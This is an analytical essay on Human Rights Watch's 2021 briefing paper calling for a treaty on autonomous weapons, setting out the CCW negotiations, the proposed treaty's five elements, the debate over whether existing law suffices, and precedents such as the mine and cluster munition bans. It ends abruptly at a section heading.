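# "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" (2021): Human Rights Watch's case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

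## The report, the talks it was written for, and the treaty it proposes

An autonomous weapons system selects and attacks targets based on sensor inputs rather than a person's choice of target. In *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, a 23-page briefing paper published on 1 December 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School asked states to negotiate a treaty on such weapons. They worry most about fully autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which they define as autonomous weapons systems that operate without meaningful human control. They want the law to require such control, which roughly means that a person must understand an attack, and be able to influence it, well enough to judge it and answer for it.

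The paper came out twelve days before a UN conference in Geneva that had the power to open treaty negotiations. Governments had by then discussed autonomous weapons for eight years without negotiating a treaty.

### The publishers and their campaign

Human Rights Watch is an international organisation that investigates abuses and presses governments to change their conduct. The Clinic trains law students and does legal research and advocacy. The two began their joint work on the subject with Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which classified robotic weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts without human input. Human Rights Watch and the Clinic counted the last kind as fully autonomous, together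 with any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision was so limited that it made no difference. They wanted an absolute ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, started work with the same aim in April 2013. Human Rights Watch co-founded the coalition and, according to its *Shaking the Foundations*, coordinated it. By December 2021 the coalition had more than 185 member organisations in 67 countries, according to *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch's press release for the briefing paper. Bonnie Docherty, who held posts at both Human Rights Watch and the Clinic, prepared the Campaign's treaty proposal with help from Clinic students.

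The paper is advocacy for its publishers' own proposal. Its quotations from diplomats are easy to trust because many of the footnotes lead to the UN's audio recordings. Its claims about how much support the proposal has need more care, as do those in its immediate predecessor, Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021). For that paper, published in August, the two organisations went through the statements governments had made at a meeting in September 2020. Of the 46 states that spoke, at least 30 used the term "human control", and at least 16 of those spoke of "meaningful human control". The publishers found that these views closely matched the Campaign's treaty elements, which they had drafted themselves. They also wrote that a majority of the parties to the convention agreed on the need for a treaty, although only 56 of the 125 parties had taken part in the meeting. The December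 paper makes a similar claim, counting at least 20 individual states plus the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, not all of them parties. The claimed majority depends heavily on how one counts statements by blocs.

### The Convention on Conventional Weapons in December 2021

The talks took place under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty to which states can add protocols. The convention itself contains general provisions, including those on joining and on adopting new protocols, while the protocols contain the bans and restrictions, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Of the five protocols, the two publishers most readily cite Protocol IV of 1995, which banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them.

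In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold a first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, which took place the following May. They later handed the work to a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties, discusses the subject and reports by consensus. Only the parties, not the group, can open negotiations, and the natural occasion is the Review Conference they hold about every five years. The sixth was held on 13–17 December 2021, according to UNODA.

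In 2019 the parties had told the group to prepare recommendations for that conference on "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for these weapons. The phrase could cover a treaty, a political declaration or a list of good practices. Docherty (2020) called it "intentionally ambiguous" in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a set of questions and answers on the Campaign's proposal. By the autumn of 2021 states were arguing over whether the group could recommend negotiations, and Russia and Israel were among those that doubted it. Human Rights Watch and the Clinic replied that the mandate included the "development" of a framework and argued, citing a dictionary, that developing something includes negotiating it.

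Decisions under the CCW require consensus, so one objecting state can block them, even on small matters. Russia stayed away from the September 2020 meeting, which many delegates joined online because of the pandemic, and afterwards insisted that the meeting had "no official status". Human Rights Watch reports that this dispute contributed to the postponement of the parties' annual meeting in November 2020. The parties did not agree on a programme of work until April 2021.

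A new protocol required three decisions, each by consensus. The expert group would recommend a negotiating mandate, the Review Conference would adopt one (with or without the recommendation), and the parties would then negotiate and adopt a text. India, Russia and the United States held that existing law was sufficient and opposed a new instrument. Russia proposed to continue the discussions until the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, and South Korea was open to a political declaration. States that wanted a treaty could accept more discussion or a non-binding outcome, or they could take the matter to another forum.

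"Crunch Time on Killer Robots" makes three recommendations to states. First, they should voice support for a legally binding instrument at the expert group's session of 2–8 December and again at the Review Conference. Second, they should ask for an instrument that combines bans and regulations to preserve meaningful human control, and that bans autonomous weapons systems that target people. Third, they should agree on a mandate to negotiate a CCW protocol or, if that fails, commit to start negotiations elsewhere as soon as possible, either in an independent process or through the UN General Assembly.

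The authors thought a mandate unlikely, so the second half of the third recommendation is the most important part of their advice in practice. Docherty had already written in February 2020 that a strong treaty would probably require leaving the CCW. As the authors expected, the Review Conference ended without a negotiating mandate.

### The five elements of the proposed treaty

The briefing paper lists the treaty's contents in five short points. The reasoning behind them is mostly in earlier documents, especially *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which the Clinic drafted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. None of these documents contains treaty language, because the drafters leave that to the negotiating states.

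The proposal begins with the treaty's scope, which would include every weapons system that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor inputs. It would apply regardless of how sophisticated the system is or whether it can learn. The treaty would cover a simple device that fires when a reading matches a stored profile, but not a very advanced drone whose pilot chooses each target.

The second element is a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It regulates conduct rather than a type of machine, so it still applies to technology the drafters did not foresee. Because it refers to the "use of force", it also covers policing as well as war. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) compares it to Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants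 and leaves the detail to later articles.

Everything then turns on when control is meaningful. The Campaign's text sorts the ingredients into three groups:

- Decision-making: the operator understands the surroundings and how the system works, including what it might take for a target, and has enough time to deliberate.
- Technology: the system is predictable and reliable, passes relevant information to the operator, and lets a person intervene after activation.
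- Operation: there are limits on how long the system runs, over what area, against which types of target, and on the time between a human's legal assessment and the strike.

None of these is enough alone. The drafters set no minimum for any of them and left the question of which should become legal requirements to further analysis. Docherty describes control as a spectrum, but says an operator who merely flips a switch to turn the weapon on clearly lacks it. She answers the complaint that the standard is too abstract by saying that law often works this way. For example, commanders are criminally liable for subordinates over whom they have "effective" control, and courts and governments have clarified the meaning of "effective" over time. This is a fair reply about law in general, but it doesn't help a weapons designer determine in advance whether a new system meets the standard.

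The third element is a ban on developing, producing and using systems that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Such systems lack that control by design, however a commander uses them. The Campaign's examples are systems too complex for their users to understand, which might apply force based on prior machine learning or allow critical parameters to change without human authorisation. Similarly, the Mine Ban Treaty outlaws mines that a victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after looking at who is there.

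Fourth, the treaty would ban autonomous weapons systems that target people. Such systems use data such as weight, heat or sound to represent a human being, and the main objections to them concern dignity and bias in the data. Docherty states that the ban would apply even where the system operates under meaningful human control. The proposal became firmer over time. In November 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote only that a treaty "could" include the ban, and Human Rights Watch's *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty* (2020) still used "could" in June 2020. By December 2021 the ban was one of the five elements and part of a formal recommendation. At least 13 states had objected to the use of autonomous weapons against people at the September 2020 meeting.

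The fifth element, positive obligations, would require states to ensure that they use all remaining systems only with meaningful human control. The treaty might require operators to understand a system before activating it, set minimum standards of reliability, or limit where and for how long a system can operate. This element covers controllable weapons that somebody uses without control, while the third covers weapons that nobody could control.

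The treaty's scope is much wider than its two bans because the drafters did not trust anyone, including themselves, to list the dangerous types in advance. A wide scope obliges states to assess every system that works by sensor processing, so that a troublesome one can't escape review by falling outside a definition. States might well keep most of the weapons they assess. Docherty adds that examining existing weapons may help states work out what meaningful control means in practice. The drawback is that countries with missile defences would have to accept obligations on equipment that the Campaign does not want them to give up.

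### Three weapons under the five elements

This illustration, which is mine rather than Docherty's, uses a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, a loitering munition that circles until it detects a radar emitter and then dives on it, and a drone that searches for human figures and attacks them. Docherty does discuss weapons like the ship's gun.

| Element | Ship's gun | Radar-seeking munition | Drone seeking people |
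|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| General obligation | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Ban on systems that lack control by nature | Does not apply | Doubtful | Doubtful, but makes no difference |
| Ban on targeting people | Does not apply | Probably does not apply | Applies |
| Positive obligations | Apply; navies may already meet them | Apply, and probably decide the matter | None left to apply |

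The treaty would regulate guns like the American Phalanx, but Docherty judges that it would be unlikely to restrict the use of the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome. Both systems work within tight parameters in relatively controlled surroundings, fire at munitions rather than people, and leave an opportunity for a human override.

How the treaty would treat the radar-seeking munition depends largely on how a commander uses it. An officer who sends it over a stretch of open sea for ten minutes, knowing that the only radar there belongs to an enemy warship, has judged that particular attack. If the same munition circles over a province for six hours, it could attack a radar that starts up beside a hospital in the fourth hour without anyone having judged that attack. Since the hardware is identical, the natural remedy is the fifth element's limits on time and area. But if the munition has no link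 through which anyone could call it off, a state might argue that it lacks control by nature and belongs under the ban. The elements do not settle this, because they never specify which ingredients of control are indispensable. Machine learning adds a second doubt, because the Campaign's examples can mean that any learned target recogniser is suspect, or only one whose behaviour its users cannot predict or explain. A munition that identifies radars with a neural network might be suspect on the first reading but not the second. The ban on targeting people would probably not apply, even though the strike may kill the radar's operators, because that ban seems to concern what the sensor profile represents, which here is a piece of equipment.

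The treaty would ban the drone outright under the fourth element, however closely an officer supervises it and however small the area. The point at which such a drone stops being an autonomous weapons system is uncertain. If a pilot watches the video and picks each target, the drone falls outside the treaty's scope because a person has determined the object of attack. If the software picks out a figure and the operator has three seconds to press "approve", the publishers' 2012 position on nominal supervision suggests treating the drone as autonomous, but the five elements of 2021 contain no rule for that case.

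## Whether existing law is enough

All governments in the Geneva talks accept that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is adequate. The main positions had barely changed by November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel said that existing law was sufficient, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that it did not sufficiently address the specific risks of these weapons. Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called that month for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

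In 2021, Human Rights Watch and the Clinic gave five grounds for new law: the law of war, ethics, human rights law, accountability and security. The grounds they put first are probably not their strongest.

### Distinction and proportionality

The principle of distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians. Combatants often wear no uniform, and a soldier in uniform who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target. Identifying a lawful target can mean reading tone of voice, facial expression, body language and local custom. Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot do this, because programmers must instruct them in advance and only humans can identify with other humans.

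Proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A machine that confuses soldiers with civilians will get both wrong. Comparing them also requires judgement, and the ICRC's commentary on the rule calls it a question of "common sense and good faith". Small changes in the facts at the moment of attack can change the right answer, so nobody could program every case beforehand.

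The fullest official reply came in 2024, when the United States set out its views for the UN Secretary-General. It pointed out that the law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, as the CCW's expert group had agreed in 2019, so the weapon itself doesn't have to make any legal judgement. The commander has to intend to strike military objectives, refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm is excessive, and take feasible precautions, such as changing the time or place of the attack. Commanders may rely on a machine to pick targets if they do so in good faith and with due diligence, which depends on the machine's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt had argued in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons that a weapon that can't recognise civilians may still be lawful where there are none, such as on a remote stretch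 of sea.

This answers much of Human Rights Watch's case. A commander who knows that a drone cannot recognise surrender, and sends it where enemy soldiers are likely to surrender, is already breaking the law. But the reply leaves open how long before a strike the commander may make the necessary judgments. The radar-seeking munition that circles for six hours raises this problem, and the American test of due diligence doesn't limit how long a weapon may operate or over how large an area. Existing law is vague on this point, and more capable munitions wouldn't make it clearer.

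The claims about what machines cannot do have also become less convincing. Even in 2021, a system trained on examples could respond to scenes that nobody had programmed into it, and current AI models can interpret images and speech that their makers never anticipated. Recognising a surrender through smoke, when some enemies fake surrender, is much harder, but it is an engineering problem. If engineers solved it, a ban justified only by machines' failure at it would lose its justification. The objection about weighing lives is more durable. Engineers can test whether a system recognises a tank, but they can't test whether it weighs lives correctly without an agreed answer to questions such as how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, and no such answer exists.

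### Whether autonomy spares civilians

Opponents of a treaty argue that it could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States wrote that AI can combine data from several sensors to identify targets better, choose a more exact point of aim, and let commanders wait and watch longer before striking. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) also mentions more precise targeting and fewer civilian deaths. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes, the United States argued that hampering such innovation would contradict the humanitarian purposes of the CCW.

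These documents describe how autonomy might help but give no casualty figures to show that it does. Most of the benefits they list don't require a machine to choose the target. Better identification and more time to watch, for example, would help just as much if a person approved every strike. Letting a machine choose the target matters most where people are too slow, as in missile defence, or where jamming has cut the link to the operator. The proposed treaty would not affect most missile defences, so the serious dispute about benefits is over attacks on people and attacks in places where civilians and soldiers mix.

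In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako compares Russia's version of the claim that existing law is enough with its conduct in Ukraine. Civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120 per cent in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured. Russian operators have deliberately hunted civilians with drones steered by fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect.

This is strong evidence against trusting Russia's assurances, but it has little bearing on autonomy. The pilots chose whom to attack, so the proposed treaty would not cover those drones. They also had full control and showed no compassion, which is awkward for Human Rights Watch and the Clinic's argument that removing humans from these decisions removes the restraint of compassion.

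### The Martens Clause and human dignity

The Martens Clause is an old provision of the law of war for cases that no treaty covers. Under the version in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in such cases. "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" argues that all three support its position. It says that humans have always made the decision to use force, and that machines lack compassion and cannot understand what a life is worth. As evidence of public conscience, it cites opinion surveys and appeals from Nobel laureates, faith leaders and AI experts.

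The argument from custom is the weakest of these. The United States noted that armed forces have used weapons that select and engage targets, including the Aegis and Patriot air defences, for decades without legal controversy. It also draws the opposite conclusion from the principle of humanity, arguing that if a technology protects civilians better, using it is probably more ethical than refusing it.

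The argument also has a logical difficulty. If the clause already outlaws these weapons, a treaty would only restate existing law. If it doesn't, the clause gives states a moral reason to make new law, and the argument becomes one about ethics.

Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, made the ethical point directly in 2021 when they asked whether states should use a weapon even if they lawfully can. The authors rely here on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that dignity depends on who decides to kill and how, as well as on the outcome. On Asaro's account, the one who decides must:

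1. recognise a human being as a human being;
2. understand the value of life and the significance of losing it;
3. reflect on the reasons for killing and rationally conclude that it is justified.

The authors say that fully autonomous weapons inherently cannot do this, and that machines cannot be moral agents anyway.

This objection holds up much better against progress in AI. A drone that never misidentified anyone would still kill people whom no human being had considered. (A very capable machine might arguably satisfy the first and third conditions. Whether it could satisfy the second is a matter of dispute among philosophers, and better sensors won't settle it.)

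But soldiers already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery crew that shells a trench may never see the soldiers in it. A defender of Asaro can answer that someone at least judged that the enemy held that trench at that time, whereas the commander of a drone that hunts people judged only that someone matching a profile might appear. I think that difference is real but one of degree, and the proposed ban on targeting people treats it as a sharp line. India accepts some of this reasoning, even though it doubts the need for a treaty. In its 2025 working paper, India argues that the legal and ethical questions arise mainly from machines' power over life and death and the implications for dignity, and it would limit regulation to systems designed for use against humans.

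"Crunch Time on Killer Robots" also warns of algorithmic bias, because training data tend to disfavour groups that are already disadvantaged. New Zealand pointed to bias in civilian uses of algorithms. Better data and testing could reduce this problem, so bias is a weaker basis for a permanent ban than dignity is.

### Who answers for a mistake

*Crunch Time on Killer Robots* argues that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. A court would struggle to convict a commander or operator who could neither predict nor control what the weapon did. Legal and practical obstacles also protect the programmer and the manufacturer from civil claims, and nobody can punish a robot. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC also warned in a joint appeal that errors by such weapons would make it harder to hold perpetrators to account in war crimes cases, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross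 call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The United States replies that a state remains responsible for everything its armed forces do with these weapons, and that individuals remain responsible for their own violations. It adds that automatic logs could make investigations easier. India states more categorically in its working paper that ultimate responsibility "will always rest with the human operator/user".

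Suppose a commander deploys an autonomous drone and it kills a family. If the commander sent it into a crowded market knowing that it could not tell civilians from fighters, the commander is guilty, as with any other weapon. If the commander never found out how well the drone worked, the commander failed the American standard of due diligence, though whether this is a crime depends on the law the court applies. But if the commander relied in good faith on a well-tested system in a suitable place, a court will probably find that nobody committed a crime.

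So whoever decides to deploy the weapon is still responsible for that decision, but not always for the particular deaths. The same is true when a missile's guidance fails, and few people think that requires a new treaty. Autonomy, however, could make such cases more common. A soldier who deliberately shot that family would be a war criminal, but if a machine selected them as a target, their deaths would be an accident. The more target selection armies hand to machines, the more killings could count as accidents rather than crimes. The victims might still have a claim against the state, but no individual would be criminally responsible.

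Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in 2013 that a gap in individual criminal liability may be acceptable, because insisting on such liability could block machines that would reduce civilian harm. Their argument is coherent, but it depends on the machines actually reducing that harm.

The opposing governments' proposals suggest that the gap in responsibility is possible. In 2023, the United States and six other states submitted draft articles that would forbid designing autonomous weapons to conduct attacks that "would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators". The rule would be unnecessary if commanders and operators were always responsible. More capable AI doesn't remove the problem, and may worsen it if users find a system's behavior harder to predict.

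### Policing and human rights law

International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, but police and border guards could also use autonomous weapons. Human rights law applies everywhere and is stricter about killing, which must be necessary to protect life, a last resort and proportionate. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* argues that applying these conditions takes human judgement, and that an accountability gap would violate victims' right to a remedy. According to Edwards's summary, the same publishers' *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warned that autonomous weapons could misidentify targets, discriminate against vulnerable groups and leave gaps in accountability.

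Several governments want to keep human rights law out of the discussion. India (2025) told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it does not accept human rights obligations in armed conflict. In a June 2026 paper on military AI in general, the Russian Federation (2026) called it "counterproductive" to bring ethics and human rights law into the talks, and said that neither was a sufficient basis for banning weapons.

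These replies concern the battlefield and don't answer the point about policing, where the law of war doesn't apply. Human rights law does apply, however, and a police drone that killed anyone who matched a sensor profile would almost always violate the requirement that lethal force be a last resort. "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" therefore identifies a gap in the law of war but not in international law as a whole. A treaty would mainly make the existing rule more specific and apply it earlier, to stop a police force from acquiring the drone instead of condemning the killing afterwards.

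### Development, production and the review of new weapons

The authors' security argument has four parts:

- States would race to keep up with one another's autonomous weapons.
- The weapons would spread to armed groups and criminals, because they need no rare materials and are easier to mass-produce than nuclear weapons.
- Governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers, as Pakistan argued in 2021.
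- Machines acting at high speed could escalate a conflict before people could stop it.

An arms race and the spread of weapons begin before the weapons are used. "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" argues that the law of war comes too late for these risks because it focuses on use, so a treaty should also ban development and production.

Governments that oppose a treaty often point to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Existing law therefore already applies at the development stage, which "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" understates when it contrasts use with production.

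But Article 36 is a limited safeguard. Reviewers ask whether the *use* of a weapon would be illegal, and a weapon can pass that test and still start an arms race. The article prescribes no method and doesn't oblige states to publish the results, which Russia considers an advantage because it leaves room for national differences. It also doesn't bind every state. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls reviews a legal obligation for "many states", and the United States, India and Israel are not parties to the protocol. The United States does conduct legal reviews, and its defence department requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. That may well be more rigorous than what many parties to the protocol do, but it is a national policy that the US government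 can change.

In its *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025), India objected to any rules on design and development, saying they would stigmatise technology and slow research. It also said that the law of war ties prohibitions to the effects of use "unless specifically constrained by legal instruments or treaties". Human Rights Watch and the Clinic could agree with this, since they are asking for such a treaty, so India's real objection is to the stigma and slower research it expects a treaty to cause.

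On security, the United States considers it premature to conclude that autonomous weapons lead to escalation, since responsible states have deployed them for many years without that result. It adds that losing an uncrewed vehicle puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing a crew. Pakistan also reasons from the fact that no soldier dies, but concludes that this makes war easier to start. Both could be right. The American examples are mostly air and missile defences, so they provide little evidence about the main fear in "Crunch Time on Killer Robots", which is the spread of weapons cheap enough for almost anyone to buy. Progress in AI strengthens the security argument for a treaty, since better weapons are more tempting to copy.

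### Disagreement as a reason for new law

"Crunch Time on Killer Robots" also argues that the dispute over whether the law is adequate shows "dangerous confusion" about how it applies. It doesn't necessarily, since two governments can agree on exactly what the law requires and disagree about whether it requires enough. The paper quotes a more careful version of the argument from the ICRC, which says that if states read the law differently, some may use weapons that others consider illegal.

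There is good evidence that states disagree about human control of weapons. Russia says that each state decides for itself what form this control takes. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control", arguing that an operator can control every part of a weapon and still approve its suggestions without thinking. In its 2026 paper, Russia also says that states need a clear, shared understanding of how existing rules apply to military AI before they can fulfil their obligations. The case for clarifying the law is therefore strong even on the statements of a treaty's opponents, though a treaty is only one way to clarify it.

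In 2021, Portugal proposed that states compile the existing law on autonomous weapons in a non-binding document, modelled on the Montreux Document, which does the same for private military and security companies. Portugal said this would not rule out a treaty. Russia, India, Australia and the United States welcomed the idea. Austria answered that academics and civil society had already done the work, and the Philippines called the exercise a "distraction". Human Rights Watch and the Clinic feared that it would take time and energy away from work on a treaty.

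Austria's objection is not very convincing, because a compilation agreed by governments carries more weight than one by professors. The Philippines had the better argument. States that disagreed about human control would have had to leave that question vague to agree on a compendium, and a restatement of the law of war would have added nothing on policing or production. Opponents of a treaty could then have pointed to the document as proof that the work was finished.

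A treaty could answer those questions, but only for the states that joined it. The United States argued in its November 2026 working paper that non-binding rules would avoid separate legal regimes for countries that ratified a treaty and those that did not. If the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stay out, they keep their own reading of the law, and the treaty helps only if it still changes their behaviour.

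## Whether a treaty made without the main military powers can work

Human Rights Watch and the Clinic expected the consensus rule to block a CCW protocol, so their advice depends on whether states can make a useful treaty elsewhere. Between 1996 and 2017, states made three treaties outside the CCW, on antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Whether those treaties change what the strongest armies do is harder to show, and the war in Ukraine has weakened the best examples of this.

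### An independent process or the General Assembly

An independent process begins when a government that wants a treaty invites others to a conference. The governments that agree endorse a declaration committing them to negotiate by a set date. A small core group drafts the text and revises it over several conferences in different countries. The group then takes the text to a final negotiation, where a two-thirds majority can settle any disputed point of substance.

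On the other route, supporters propose a resolution in the UN General Assembly to convene a negotiating conference. No single state can block the resolution, and the conference on nuclear weapons also used a two-thirds rule. But on both routes, a treaty binds only the states that join it.

Since the voting rules are much the same, the choice depends on authority, speed and access. Nearly every state belongs to the UN General Assembly, so "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" predicts that opponents will find its treaties harder to dismiss. The Assembly is also slower. By mid-2015 more than 100 states had pledged to prohibit nuclear weapons, and the Assembly responded with a working group to consider the possibility. It ordered negotiations only after that group finished, and they took another seven months.

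Campaigners have less access at the UN too. In the two independent processes, they had almost the same standing as governments. At the UN nuclear negotiations, they could attend plenary sessions but not the working groups that wrote the text. "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" concludes that an independent process "may prove to be the most inclusive and efficient alternative".

Human Rights Watch is not neutral about campaigners' access to negotiations, since it co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition, which led the non-governmental organisations in one of those processes. Campaigners did improve both treaties, but a state that mainly wants to pressure reluctant powers might reasonably prefer the UN's authority to a larger role for campaigners.

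### The precedents

In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines without banning them. That October, Canada hosted 75 states that wanted a ban, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The negotiations that followed became known as the Ottawa Process. After conferences in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, states adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997.

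Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and, like mines, go on killing people for years. Israel used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon months before the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, which declined to open negotiations on them. Norway announced the Oslo Process on the conference's last day.

The nuclear treaty came out of frustration with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties had failed to agree on disarmament. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, and the states that wanted a ban then took the matter to the General Assembly.

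| Treaty | Forum | Launch to adoption | Votes | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol IV on blinding lasers | CCW | Adopted at the First Review Conference, 1995 | None (consensus) | 96 to 119 (range for all CCW protocols, 2022) |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Ottawa Process | October 1996 to September 1997 (under a year) | None | 162 (2026) |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Oslo Process | February 2007 to May 2008 (15 months) | None; 107 states adopted it by acclamation | 112 (2026) |
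| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | UN General Assembly | December 2016 to July 2017 (7 months from the mandate) | Mandate 113 to 35, 13 abstentions; adoption 122 to 1, 1 abstention | 68 (October 2022) |

Neither independent process needed a vote, but the possibility of one mattered because a state that held out knew the others could go ahead without its agreement. In the nuclear negotiations, the voting rule decided the outcome, because the Netherlands voted against the treaty and could have blocked it under a consensus rule.

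Human Rights Watch and the Clinic cite the laser protocol because states disagreed over whether existing law already covered blinding lasers and settled the matter with a new rule. Unlike the other precedents, though, it supports the case for negotiating by consensus. The CCW parties banned blinding lasers at the same Review Conference that failed to ban landmines, so consensus does not always prevent a ban. Governments found deliberate blinding repugnant and saw hardly any military use for it, whereas many armies relied on mines. States can agree on a pre-emptive ban by consensus when none of them has to give up anything important, which is plainly not the case with autonomy.

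World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the campaigners against mines and cluster munitions gave up on the CCW after only one failed review conference, while the campaigners against autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles. The article attributes part of the delay to the pandemic.

### "An Agenda for Action"

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) came out in November, eleven months after the Sixth Review Conference. In it, the two publishers developed their argument about where to negotiate a treaty, and they no longer asked for a CCW protocol. They identified four things that the three treaties negotiated outside the CCW had in common: a shared purpose, decisions by vote, firm deadlines, and wide participation by states and civil society.

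States in these negotiations shared a purpose partly because the rules required it. To take full part in the final landmine negotiations, a state had to sign the Brussels Declaration, which committed it to negotiating a ban by the end of 1997. Other states could only observe. The cluster munition talks had a similar rule. Such rules make it harder for a government to join just to weaken the text, but they seem at odds with the claim in "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" that these processes are inclusive.

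The United States did take part in the Ottawa Process, and its requests there show how a major power's participation can create pressure to weaken a treaty. It asked for a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. Campaigners lobbied against these proposals, the other states refused them, and the United States did not join the treaty. Concessions might have brought in the most powerful military in the world, but they would also have given every other army an excuse to ask for an exception.

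Human Rights Watch and the Clinic also answer four worries that governments might have about leaving the CCW:

- Some governments feared that starting another process would look like bad faith. The authors reply that work under the CCW could continue alongside it, and that the parties' 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others.
- Others might doubt the legitimacy of a treaty made outside the UN. But the UN Secretary-General is the depositary of both independent treaties, and in 2022 they had 164 and 110 parties, about as many as the CCW's protocols or more.
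- A humanitarian process might neglect security. The authors answer that supporters of a treaty already worry about arms races and the spread of these weapons.
- The states that build the weapons might stay away.

The first three replies are good. The fourth worry is the serious one, and the response to it is mixed. "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" notes that more than half of the states with stockpiles of cluster munitions, and two-thirds of the producers and users, took part in the Oslo Process. This supports the method, because it shows that outside processes can include states with something to give up. But the paper also presents the absence of the nuclear-armed states as an advantage, because their absence removed opposition to ambitious provisions.

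Negotiating the nuclear weapons ban outside the usual forum produced a stronger text, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Of the three treaties negotiated this way, it covers the weapons their owners value most. "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" mainly cites the ban's adoption and membership as evidence that it works. If a treaty on autonomous weapons had the same membership problem, its value would depend heavily on whether it influenced states that never joined.

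### Influence on states outside a treaty

"Crunch Time on Killer Robots" argues that a treaty made without the main military powers would work. It says the Convention on Cluster Munitions changed the conduct of states outside it, citing as evidence that the United States had launched only one cluster munition strike since states adopted the convention in 2008. The proposed mechanism is stigma. Once most governments treat a weapon as unacceptable, a state that uses it loses some of its reputation and its allies' goodwill, whether or not it has signed a treaty. In a statement to the convention's members, Human Rights Watch (2025) named the convention and this stigma as the biggest accomplishment.

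In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, the political scientist Adam Bower treats the mine ban as a hard test of whether such a treaty can work, and finds widespread changes in behaviour among both members and outsiders, including the United States. In *Undermining Norms*, published by Just Security, he adds that one much-publicised change in American mine policy had "little practical effect". CNA, an American defence research organisation, similarly observed in *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024) that the United States had followed most of the treaty's terms through five administrations without ratifying it.

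Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, the law professors who defended a gap in criminal liability, best stated the opposing view in the same 2013 essay. They expected a ban on autonomous weapons to win easy support from states that don't fight wars and to have little effect on those most likely to build the weapons. They also expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, so that even willing governments would struggle to say which step had broken the ban. On this view, a treaty would restrain the states least likely to build the weapons and might leave them worse off against an enemy that ignored it.

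The single American strike is weak evidence against this. For most of the years after 2008 the United States was fighting insurgents, often with guided weapons, and had little need for munitions that cover a wide area, so its forces might have used few of them even without a treaty. The timing of one American decision does suggest that the convention had some influence. In June 2008, weeks after states adopted it, the Pentagon ordered that by the end of 2018 its forces stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent. But it dropped the deadline in 2017, before the rule had made it give up much.

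Bower's evidence on mines is better because it covers policy over several decades, not just a count of strikes. But a norm that holds while a weapon is of little use may not hold when the weapon becomes useful again, and the war in Ukraine tested whether the norm against mines would.

### What happened when the weapons became useful again

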